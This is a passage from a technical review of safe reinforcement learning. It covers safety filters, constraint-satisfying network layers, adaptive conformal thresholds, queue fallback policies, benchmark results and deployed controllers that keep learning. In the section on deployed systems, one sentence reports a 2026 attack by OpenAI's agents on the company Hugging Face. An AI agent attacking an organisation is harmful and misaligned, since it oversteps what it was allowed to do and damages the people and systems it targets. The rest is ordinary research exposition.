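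A short plan makes the filter too restrictive. If a robot can slow by 1 metre per second in each one-second step and plans four steps ahead, its speed in the first step can be at most 3 metres per second, because it has to be at rest by the fourth. This limit applies even in an empty hall. Longer plans allow higher speeds but take longer to compute and give model errors more time to add up. An error of up to 0.1 metres per step means the plan needs 0.4 metres of extra room after four steps and 2 metres after twenty. Feedback within the plan can reduce this growth, but the filter still needs a limit on the error.

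### Output layers that satisfy the constraint

An engineer can build the constraint into the network's last layer instead of correcting its actions from outside. Suppose the ten data-centre regions may spend 0.75 in total, at known prices. The softmax function turns any eleven numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The controller multiplies the first ten shares by 0.75 to get each region's spending and leaves the eleventh share unspent. The total can't exceed 0.75, whatever weights training produces.

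For other linear limits, the last layer can use a short formula to project the network's raw output onto the permitted set. Suppose full capacity costs 1 in one region and 0.5 in another, and total spending is limited to 0.75. Raw capacities of 0.8 and 0.6 would cost 1.10, so the layer replaces them with the nearest pair that costs 0.75, which is 0.52 and 0.46. If the first price is really 1.2, those capacities cost 0.854 and break the limit. The layer guarantees only that its output satisfies the constraint as written, so that constraint has to be accurate.

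Gal Dalal and colleagues applied this projection to future safety in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They trained a model to predict how each action would change a safety measurement, assuming the effect was linear, then corrected the action with the same kind of formula. The correction is exact for the learned model, but the real system can respond differently. An engineer can also put a barrier condition into the last layer, which also requires a trustworthy model and a permitted action in every state.

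Because the correction is part of the network, training takes it into account, but this can remove the signal needed for learning. In the two-region example, raw outputs of 1.8 and 1.1 lead to the same final capacities as 0.8 and 0.6. Both pairs therefore receive the same reward, and the raw outputs may drift far outside the permitted set. If prices later fall, the correction shrinks and the action may suddenly become a poor one.

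### Adaptive thresholds

All the filters so far need either a correct model or a limit on its errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) assumes neither, but its method controls only how often predictions fail. The method adds a margin to any model's predictions and adjusts the margin after each result.

In the data centre, a network could predict the next hour's bill, and the controller could treat the prediction plus a margin as the highest likely bill. An error occurs when the real bill exceeds that total. For a target error rate of 5%, ordinary conformal prediction sets the margin at the 95th percentile of past prediction errors. This works if past and future hours are interchangeable, but it can fail after a change in prices. Gibbs and Candès therefore replace the fixed 5% with a level α_t that moves. If err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise,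 the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target and γ the step size. An error lowers the level, which widens the margin. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers it by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

Adding up the updates over T rounds cancels the intermediate levels, as in the queue proofs, and leaves

error rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

It remains to show that the level can't run away. If it falls below zero, the method makes the margin infinite, so the next prediction can't fail and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the method rules out every outcome, so an error is certain and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the error rate differs from the target by at most

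(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

With a starting level of 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.96/100 = 0.0096, so the error rate must lie between 4.04% and 5.96%, whatever happens to prices and however bad the network is. The upper limit can be tightened. Because the final level is at least −0.01, the rate can exceed the target by at most 0.06/100, which allows no more than 506 errors.

The level acts as a virtual queue, because (α_1 − α_t)/γ rises by 0.95 after an error and falls by 0.05 after a success, and so counts errors beyond the allowance. The infinite margin serves as the Slater action, since it always meets the target with 0.05 to spare. Unlike most virtual queues, this count can fall far below zero. After 1,900 rounds without an error, the level could reach 1 and the margin could shrink almost to zero. A sudden change could then cause more than 100 errors in a row before the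 margin became infinite.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. Over windows of about two years, the error rate stayed close to the target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method's guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. All 506 errors could therefore fall in the hours when an error does the most damage.

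An infinite margin is also less useful to a controller than to a forecaster. A forecaster can report that any bill is possible, but a robot cannot plan a safe path if it treats every position as possibly occupied.

### From predictions to decisions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update directly to the agent's behaviour. A single number λ sets how boldly the agent acts, for example how fast a conveyor belt runs past a robot arm. After each round, the agent observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, such as the share of items the arm failed to grasp, and sets

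λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η the step size. The infinite margin no longer exists, so the proof needs a replacement. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that if λ stays at or below some safe value for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is no more than ε. The K rounds allow for systems that take time to respond, such as a robot that can't stop at once. The same cancellation then gives

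average loss after t rounds ≤ ε + [(λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

With ε = 0.05, η = 0.01, K = 20 and a starting value 1 above the safe one, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 6.2%. For the first 126 rounds, it allows a loss of 1 in every round.

An average of this kind suits the conveyor belt, where each failed grasp matters little. In 1,000 simulated runs, the method kept the average failure rate at or below its 5% target. An average is much less suitable for navigation among people. Lekeufack and colleagues used recorded paths of real pedestrians to simulate a robot crossing a busy area, and their controller aimed for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

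| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive prediction margins, step 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | 0.80 m | Yes |
| Adaptive decisions, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adaptive decisions, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Adaptive decisions, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
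| Very cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

Every planner met the 2-metre average-distance requirement, including the one that ignored people and ran into someone. Time spent far from people made up for the moments of contact, just as steps under the limit offset steps over it in terminal violation. The adaptive controller avoided collisions at larger step sizes, and it reached the goal much sooner than the planner with adaptive margins. This result is useful, but it comes from one recorded scene and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

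The planner with adaptive margins sometimes failed because standing still wasn't safe, the problem that the sloping floor illustrates. Its margins grew until no path was left, so the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist, and that showing one does requires knowledge of the particular system. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) combines the method with barrier functions for several agents, but its bound is also on the average loss and depends on the same assumption that a safe decision exists.

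Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that the original update responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace err_t with err_t·(1 + βc), where c is the damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much damage matters. With β = 10, γ = 0.01 and a 5% target, an error with damage of 0.5 lowers the level by 0.0595 instead of 0.0095, so the controller becomes much more cautious after one serious event.

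The same cancellation now limits the average of err_t·(1 + βc) to about 0.05 in the long run. If every error did maximum damage, errors could make up at most 0.05/11, or 0.45%, of all rounds. This is an improvement where damage varies, provided the controller can always find an action that satisfies its margin. It still allows 45 of the worst possible events in 10,000 rounds, and the controller reacts to each one only afterwards. Wu and colleagues defend this type of target by arguing that strict safety is often unattainable when the dynamics are unknown and changing.

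### When the filter is itself a network

ACoFi, a method by Huriot and colleagues, adapts the threshold of a learned safety filter. A network estimates how safe the system will be after a proposed action, and a positive value means the system should still be able to avoid failure. If the value is below the threshold, the filter hands control to a learned backup policy. A fixed threshold is unreliable because the estimates get worse in unfamiliar states, so ACoFi raises the threshold when recent estimates have been too high.

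ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, at most a chosen fraction of steps lead to a safety value below the predicted bound. But that later safety value comes from the same network that made the prediction. If the network fails to detect a glass door, it may rate every step towards the door as safe, and the method will record no error until the robot hits it. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and don't assume that the backup policy is safe.

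ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals using only camera images. Without a filter, the car spent an average of 287 out of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. A fixed threshold cut this to 140, and the strictest version of ACoFi cut it to 20. ACoFi was clearly better by this measure, but the measure relies on the network under test. Both filters also prevented most of the useful work, cutting the number of goals reached per run from 5.9 to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest ACoFi.

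More caution can make a learned filter less safe. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), an unfiltered policy failed in 46% of 50 trials. One learned filter reduced the failure rate to 2%, but another reduced it only to 22%. The weaker filter was too cautious and switched to its backup policy too often, which led the backup into states unlike its training data. The paper's remedy is to combine several filters and test the combination under the conditions in which it will run. An agent that keeps learning would need a new test after each significant update, because its new policy visits different states.

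A hand-written backup policy avoids some of these problems. For example, the intervention method of Wigmore and colleagues relies on a policy already known to keep queues stable. Such a policy exists for many networks and machines, but usually not for a robot in a crowd.

### What the network learns behind a filter

A filter protects the system during learning, but it also changes what the network learns. Suppose the network outputs a command to move 5 metres towards the wall, the filter reduces this to 2, and the result is good. If the training software credits the result to the original command, the network learns that commanding 5 metres works well. It may keep issuing dangerous commands indefinitely, because the filter prevents their consequences. The system stays safe as long as the filter works, but engineers would have to retrain the network before relaxing or removing the filter.

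Recording the action the system actually took solves part of this problem, but the training method must also use the right probability for that action. Suppose a network gives full capacity a probability of 90% and lean capacity 10%, and a mask blocks full capacity. The controller had no choice, so this round should not change its preference between the two settings. A standard policy-gradient update that uses the original 10% would treat lean capacity as an unlikely choice. If the result was good, the update would strengthen the network's preference for lean capacity in similar states where both settings are allowed. Using the probability after masking, which is 100%, removes the error.

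Neither correction supplies data about the blocked actions. If a shield wrongly treats a bridge as unsafe, the agent never crosses it and so never collects the evidence that would correct the model. An optimistic learner normally fills such gaps by exploring, which the shield forbids. Methods such as Murali and colleagues' can expand the permitted area from its edges, but only because the limit on how quickly safety can change with distance is known.

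Jeong and colleagues avoid the loss of information by switching the mask off during training, so that the network learns from the results of overspending, and switching it on when the trained policy is in use. Training without the mask is reasonable in a simulator, where an exhausted battery does no harm. An agent that learns on real equipment has to leave the mask on, so it can learn about overspending only from a simulator, old records or a penalty for requests that the mask blocks. The size of that penalty matters, for the reasons that Wagner and colleagues give.

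## Controlled experiments with neural policies

Researchers who test a constrained agent can count its violations from its first action or only after training. Counting only after training misses the mistakes the agent makes while it learns, which are the ones that would do damage in deployment. Experiments also differ in whether the agent can start over after a mistake.

### Learning on queues that nobody resets

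A controller that faces an unusually long queue may act badly, which makes the queue longer and even less like its training data. Wigmore and colleagues named this the extrapolation loop in 2024. Their agent starts untrained and updates itself while controlling a simulated packet network in one continuous run, without simulator resets, which would hide the problem.

To stop the loop, the agent switches to a fallback policy already known to keep queues stable whenever the total backlog exceeds a threshold. At or below the threshold, the neural network chooses the action. The fallback policy is MaxWeight when each packet crosses a single link. When packets cross several links, it is Backpressure, a related rule that moves packets away from congested nodes.

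The proof of stability needs a function Φ of the backlogs, such as a multiple of their squares, that falls quickly under the fallback policy. Outside some finite set of states, the expected change in Φ must be at most −(1 + total backlog). Below the threshold, the neural network may act as badly as possible. But only finitely many states lie there, and only so many packets can arrive in one slot, so the rise in Φ has an upper limit. There is therefore a constant B such that, in every slot,

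expected change in Φ ≤ B − (1 + total backlog).

Φ is never negative, so adding up T slots gives

average expected backlog ≤ B − 1 + (starting value of Φ)/T.

The argument does not depend on the neural network, but the theorem shows only that the average backlog is finite, and B can be large. Suppose a job arrives in half of all slots, the fallback policy shortens the queue by 0.1 per slot on average, and the threshold is 22. If the neural network never served a job, the queue would stay close to 22. But with Φ equal to ten times the squared backlog, the proof bounds the average only at about 250, which is too weak for an operator whose buffer holds 100 jobs. Doubling the threshold nearly doubles the bound.

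Wigmore and colleagues set the threshold by running the fallback policy alone and recording how the drift depends on the backlog. In a network with four users, their raw measurements gave a threshold of 44, and smoothing out the noise reduced it to 22. The lower threshold speeds up learning because the agent has fewer situations to learn about. They also describe a way to raise the threshold as the agent improves, but warn against raising it steadily because the queue could grow along with it and restart the loop.

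They tested the method on four simulated networks, with five random seeds each, and measured the backlog from the first time slot to the last. They compared it with two learning methods that had no fallback policy. One was a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The other was designed for this problem and rewarded the agent for reducing the backlog before giving it any other goal. On three of the four networks, the backlog grew without limit under both methods. On the smallest network, which had two users, the backlog stayed stable in all five runs with PPO and in three with the other method.

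A random policy could keep only the smallest queueing network stable. An untrained neural network acts almost at random, so in the other three the agent was losing control of the queue before it had learnt anything. Careful updates can't help much at that point, because each one starts from data the agent has never seen.

With the fallback policy, both of Wigmore and colleagues' algorithms finished with a lower average backlog than MaxWeight or Backpressure alone on all four networks. But the better algorithm needed about 100,000 slots on the easier networks and 300,000 on the harder ones before its recent backlog fell below that of the classical rule. 300,000 slots take five minutes if each lasts a millisecond, but 34 years if the controller acts once an hour.

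This is good evidence about learning in deployment, because the count covers the whole learning period and the agent has to deal with the backlogs it creates. But the largest network had only eight nodes, and traffic came from the same distribution throughout, so the experiments don't show how the agent would handle a permanent change in traffic after it had settled on a good policy.

### Prices that change each slot or each episode

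Jeong and colleagues trained neural networks to control the base stations described earlier, where a greedy controller used up its energy too soon. One network decides which station each user asks for service. Another decides whether each station switches on and which user it serves. The researchers kept this design and the training algorithm fixed and compared two ways of penalizing energy use and handovers.

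In one version, each constraint's penalty weight is a Lagrange multiplier that changes only after each 10,000-slot episode, based on the total overuse. In the other, each weight is a virtual queue that starts every episode at zero and changes after every slot. This version's policy observes the queue lengths, so it can learn to save energy before the penalty becomes high.

For the virtual queues, Jeong and colleagues prove a limit on energy use at every point in the episode. Because a neural network needn't minimise the expression that the classical proof relies on, they add an assumption called the queue-weighted drift condition:

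average over slots 0 to τ of E[Z(t) × (energy used − allowance)] ≤ ε_Z, for every τ.

Z(t) is the queue and ε_Z is a constant that mustn't grow with the length of the run. Suppose the queue is 50, an active station uses 1 unit of energy and the allowance is 0.6. Staying on adds 50 × (1 − 0.6) = 20 to the sum, and switching off subtracts 50 × 0.6 = 30. The condition therefore holds with a small constant if the station saves energy often enough when the queue is long.

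If it does hold, the usual drift argument gives

expected energy used in n slots ≤ 0.6n + √(2(ε_Z + 0.5)·n).

Whether the bound is useful depends on ε_Z, and no theorem gives its value for a trained network. Jeong and colleagues therefore estimated it from simulated runs, taking the largest value over all stations and all points in the run. The table compares the greedy controller with two learned policies that differ in how they reward fair service. The researchers retrained both learned policies for each run length.

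| Controller | 2,000 slots | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy formula | 95.9 | 239.9 | 462.6 | 623.3 |
| Learned, rewarded for reducing service deficits | 18.7 | 35.1 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Learned, rewarded for fairness within windows | 15.9 | 33.0 | 27.7 | 33.8 |

At 10,000 slots, the greedy controller's constant was more than ten times as large as either learned policy's. Halfway through such a run, the bound allows a station to exceed its proportional share of 3,000 units by about 630 if the constant is 39, and by about 2,150 if it is 463. In training, early overspending had led to a high price later, so the learned policies cut back sooner. No station was active in 7.6% and 9.0% of slots under the two learned policies, compared with 38% under the greedy controller.

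In this case, the neural networks did better than a formula with a classical proof. But the measured constants are averages over sample runs in the same simulator that trained the policies. They don't show that the condition holds for longer runs, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, or for different traffic. An agent that kept learning would also need a new measurement after each update, since each constant applies only to the policy it was measured on.

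Multiplying the energy price by a fixed factor made the learned policies react sooner. The next table shows results for the policy rewarded for fairness within windows and for a similar policy trained with multipliers.

| Test | Pricing | Measured ε_Z | Slots with no active station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (60% energy, 10,000 slots) | Queue × 1 | 27.7 | 9.0% |
| | Queue × 8 | 1.6 | 5.3% |
| | Multipliers | 34.1 | 7.3% |
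| Less energy (50%) | Queue × 1 | 58.8 | 17.2% |
| | Queue × 8 | 3.7 | 8.4% |
| | Multipliers | 58.6 | 7.3% |
| Shorter run (2,000 slots) | Queue × 1 | 15.9 | 16.4% |
| | Queue × 8 | 3.5 | 8.3% |
| | Multipliers | 11.5 | 5.4% |

Under the classical bound, a higher price weakens the performance guarantee. In these tests, however, a higher price improved performance because the stations no longer ran out of energy early. A factor of 16 brought little further benefit in the standard test and left some energy unused. Jeong and colleagues recommend factors between 4 and 8 for the conditions they tested, but do not claim that this range holds elsewhere.

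The constant doesn't fully predict the quality of service. With less energy, the unscaled queue and the multipliers had almost identical constants, yet the queue left more than twice as many slots without a station. One likely reason is that the stations with multipliers were on in only 43.5% of slots, although they could have been on in 50%, so fewer of them ran out of energy.

Multipliers have the advantage in short runs because the trained price applies from the first slot, but they take longer to learn. In the second table, the queue policies had ten training episodes in every test, while the multiplier policies needed 70 in the first two tests and 100 in the shorter run. If each episode were a monthly budget in a working system, 70 episodes would take nearly six years, compared with ten months for the queue policies.

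### What the mask contributed

Jeong and colleagues trained the networks with the action mask off and reset every budget at the start of each episode. Their main results come from testing the trained policies with the mask on. These results therefore measure how well a policy spreads its budget over a run and do not include the number of violations committed during learning.

When the researchers ran the finished policies without the mask, at least 96% of runs under every learned method broke an energy or handover budget. A run fails if it exceeds any one of 23 budgets (three for stations and 20 for users) by any amount, so individual budgets may have failed much less often. If each failed independently in only 13% of runs, about 96% of runs would still contain a failure. Even so, training alone clearly didn't produce a policy that respects a hard budget. The simple subtraction in the mask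 kept runs within budget, and the learned prices affected only how much service was lost as a result.

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports near-zero violation rates for a learned controller in simulated drone swarms and emergency networks. The learned part of the controller manages latency and energy budgets, while a fixed layer beneath it enforces collision avoidance and limits on transmission power. The low violation rates are therefore no evidence that the neural network learnt to avoid collisions.

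### Simulated robots with a cost limit of zero

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to give researchers a common set of tests for constrained learning. Simulated robots must complete tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing an object, and Safety Gym records when they touch hazards. Jiaming Ji and colleagues later took over the project and extended it as Safety Gymnasium (2023), which remains a common benchmark.

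Studies on this benchmark often allow an average cost of 25 per episode. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven of its tasks.

SB-TRPO keeps the small policy updates of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). When the current policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues show that this can teach the agent to avoid a state altogether. In their example, the agent can move to a second state, where one action is costly and the other is safe and earns a reward. Avoiding the second state reduces cost fastest, so CPO never makes the agent more likely to go there and collect the reward safely.

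SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the greatest cost reduction available, normally 75%, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. Suppose the best cost-reducing step would lower the estimated cost by 2, while the best reward-improving step would raise it by 1. The update must lower the cost by 1.5, so the algorithm combines five sixths of the first step with one sixth of the second:

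(5/6) × (−2) + (1/6) × 1 = −1.5.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states, an exact version of this procedure converges to zero cost whenever a zero-cost policy exists. The guarantee for the neural-network version covers only sufficiently small steps with exact gradients, but that version relies on estimated gradients.

The tests used five random seeds and 20 million steps of training per seed. These are the results for one of the harder tasks, in which a simple robot has to reach a series of goals among many hazards:

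| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

Every method in the table had a cost limit of zero, and none came close to meeting it. Safer robots completed less of their task. SB-TRPO offers a reasonable compromise, but nearly a third of its episodes still included a violation. Its average cost over all episodes was 18, so the episodes with violations must have had an average cost of about 56, which is much more than occasional brief contact with a hazard.

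Some tasks were much easier. When a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 860 with an average cost of 0.00028, and CPO earned 880 with a recorded cost of zero. Both methods are reported as 100% violation-free, although SB-TRPO's positive cost means it must have broken the limit at least once. When a simulated car had to drive in a circle, SB-TRPO earned 7.5 at a cost of 0.28, and CPO earned 0.96 at a cost of 0.98.

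Wagner and colleagues suggest that the same lack of information limits all the methods. As a policy becomes safer, violations become rarer, so each batch of training data contains less information about how to prevent the remaining ones. They recommend adding safeguards in deployment. Relaxing the cost limit to 15 made the older methods less safe and did not substantially increase reward on the easier tasks.

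These figures are averages over the last 50 episodes of training. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each seed runs for 20,000 episodes, so the averages cover only the last 0.25%. This fits Wagner and colleagues' assumption that violations during training do no harm. For an agent that learns in deployment, the other 99.75% of episodes would matter more.

### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that counts safety costs throughout learning. The agent starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on previously recorded data. It also learns a model of the system, which it uses to forecast costs and practise new behaviour. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the total would reach the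 limit, the agent follows the cautious policy instead.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It may take an action with a forecast cost of 5, since the total would be 9. If the forecast were 7, the total would be 11 and the cautious policy would take over. SOOPER's fallback policy depends on a prediction, so it can step in before anything has visibly gone wrong, whereas the one used by Wigmore and colleagues responds to the current backlog. Unlike a backlog threshold, SOOPER's method needs a trustworthy model.

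The agent trains inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from there, so it learns to keep control only where it can do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the model improves, its forecasts become less pessimistic and the agent can act in more places.

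Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the cautious policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial information, that the real system changes smoothly at a known maximum rate, and that the model's error estimates are correct. In the experiments, they estimate the error from the disagreement between several neural networks, which can all be wrong in the same way.

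The theorem also requires a very pessimistic forecast, which adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the system has four state variables, the noise level is 0.1 and the other factors in the formula are 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 in every step then adds about 300 to the forecast, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. The cautious policy would therefore stay in control until the model was extremely accurate.

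On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the correct ones. They recorded the largest cost at any stage of learning, with five seeds per task. SOOPER met the limit on all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met it. It did the same in a test with camera images and in one where the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

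SOOPER was then tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving commands 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that a neural policy can learn on physical equipment without exceeding a cost limit, though it covers only one small car and one short task.

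In the simulations, each recorded cost was normally an average over 128 runs, so 127 low-cost runs could hide a disastrous one. The theorem has the same weakness because it limits only the expected cost.

SOOPER also depends on resets. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 1,000 is weighted about 23,000 times less than the same cost at the start. In an unbroken run, if the agent hadn't used up its budget early, even a forecast of very high costs would eventually be discounted too heavily to trigger the cautious policy under the theorem's rule. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. Wigmore and colleagues' method handles that case, but only for queues with a known stabilising rule.

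### What a run of clean trials can show

Suppose a policy goes through many episodes without a violation. Its true violation rate may still be above zero, because a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without failing. In general, if the rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

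p ≈ 3/n.

A batch of 128 episodes without violations is therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.3%. With 3,000 violation-free episodes, the upper limit falls to 0.1%. If 1,000 robots each completed ten episodes a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten violations every day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million violation-free episodes. At 1,000 steps each, that is three billion steps, 150 times as many as Wagner and colleagues used to train one policy. A single violation in n episodes raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

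The formula requires independent trials of the same policy, but a learning agent changes its policy with every update, so episodes without a violation before an update are evidence only about the old policy. Researchers can instead treat a complete run, from the first action to the end of learning, as a single trial. Most experiments then have only five trials, one for each seed. Five runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% (the approximation 3/n is too rough for such a small n). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 complete runs without a violation.

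This calculation is unnecessary when a guard has been proved to work. The budget mask prevents overspending in every possible run, provided the costs it uses are correct, so testing it 300 times would mainly check for programming errors.

Where no such proof exists, engineers can use a simulator more effectively by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a brake fault occurs in one run out of 10,000. In ordinary testing, 3,000 runs would probably include no fault. If engineers instead introduce the fault in all 3,000 runs and see no crash, the crash rate given a fault is at most about 0.1%, so crashes from this cause happen in at most about one run in ten million. This estimate requires engineers to know how often the fault occurs and to simulate it accurately. Researchers could similarly start a queue controller with backlogs far larger than those in its training data and see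 whether it recovers.

Simulation is also good at exposing weaknesses. The backlog grew without limit on three of Wigmore and colleagues' networks, which was enough to show that those learning methods can't be relied on without a fallback policy. A clean record in simulation is much weaker evidence that a method is reliable, because a simulator covers only the conditions its designers included. For example, a vehicle that always skids on ice could complete three million journeys without skidding in a simulator that has no ice. If 0.1% of its real journeys are on icy roads, it will still skid on one real journey in a thousand.

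## Reports from deployed systems that keep learning

Few companies let a neural network keep changing while customers use it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model's weights typically stay fixed after deployment. An agent built on one can still change its behaviour by rewriting its memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Serious incidents can also happen without learning. Chen and colleagues discuss the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, but they don't present self-evolution as its cause.

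At least four systems have retrained their networks on data from live use:

| System | Update interval | Limits | Published violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data-centre cooling | Not published | Operators' safety limits | None |
| Cooling trials in commercial buildings | One day | 59 on settings, 24 on sensor readings | A chart for one trial |
| Cursor Tab (code suggestions) | 1.5 to 2 hours | A target acceptance rate | None |
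| Cursor Composer (coding agent) | About 5 hours | No hard limit described | None |

All four accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and those companies choose what to publish. If ten companies ran trials and only the seven without serious violations published their results, readers would see seven trials and no serious violations.

Other industrial controllers finish learning before they go into service. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes DeepThermal, which learned only from historical records and now runs in four coal-fired power plants in China. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from a similarly trained controller in a working data centre. Neither case provides evidence about the risk of updating a controller in service.

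### Cooling systems

By August 2018, neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and looks for the settings that will use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. It discards any setting whose effect it can't predict confidently. A separate system in the data centre checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI controller breaks a limit anyway, its control ends automatically, and operators can take over at any time.

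The energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the networks were retrained or how many violations occurred. They say the engineers confined the controller to a narrow operating range for safety, which probably made violations less likely.

Outside researchers have treated Google's claims with some caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that an earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, but does count two later trials in commercial buildings.

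Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-management company Trane ran those three-month trials, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the controller chose settings every five minutes and retrained its networks every day. In about 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day, it deliberately tried a promising setting whose effect was uncertain.

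Fifty-nine of the controller's limits applied to the settings themselves, such as the target temperature for a chiller (a machine that cools water). The controller could check these exactly before acting. The other 24 applied to later sensor readings, which it had to predict. Ten networks each predicted the most extreme reading over the next 15 minutes. A filter then rejected any setting for which the average of the ten predictions plus their standard deviation exceeded the limit.

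Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the filter allows the setting, because the average plus one standard deviation is 44.7°F. If the standard deviation is 1.0°F, the total is 45.2°F and the filter rejects the setting. This margin is thin. Even if the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation were accurate, a setting that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues say that small violations of these limits were acceptable. After a larger violation, or when no setting passed the checks, the building's old rule-based controller took over.

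The learning controller used 9% less energy than the old one in one trial and 13% less in the other. Luo and colleagues report that it kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. But they give the rates only in a chart for one trial, and their own team did the measuring. Along the way, the engineers worked with Trane to correct limits so tight that both controllers kept breaking them, and conflicting limits that left no permitted setting.

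The two controllers alternated daily in the trials, so the effects of bad settings could build up for only a day before the old rules took over. The learning agents in Wigmore and colleagues' queueing experiments had no such interruption. The engineers also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller wasn't allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

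It is therefore hard to tell how much the networks contributed to the safety record. It would help to know how often the filter rejected the setting with the lowest predicted energy use and how often the old controller had to step in, but Luo and colleagues publish neither count. The conditions may also have been fairly easy, since the trials took place mostly between the warm and cool seasons. The energy savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs close to capacity.

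The trials also showed that a prediction-based filter can fail without warning. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout its records, and networks trained on those records often ignored the settings and predicted from the sensor readings alone. A filter that relies on such a network accepts or rejects every setting alike. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the engineers wrote separate tests, such as whether predicted energy use changed correctly when a chiller was switched off. They eventually trained only on data from days when the learning controller was running, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much.

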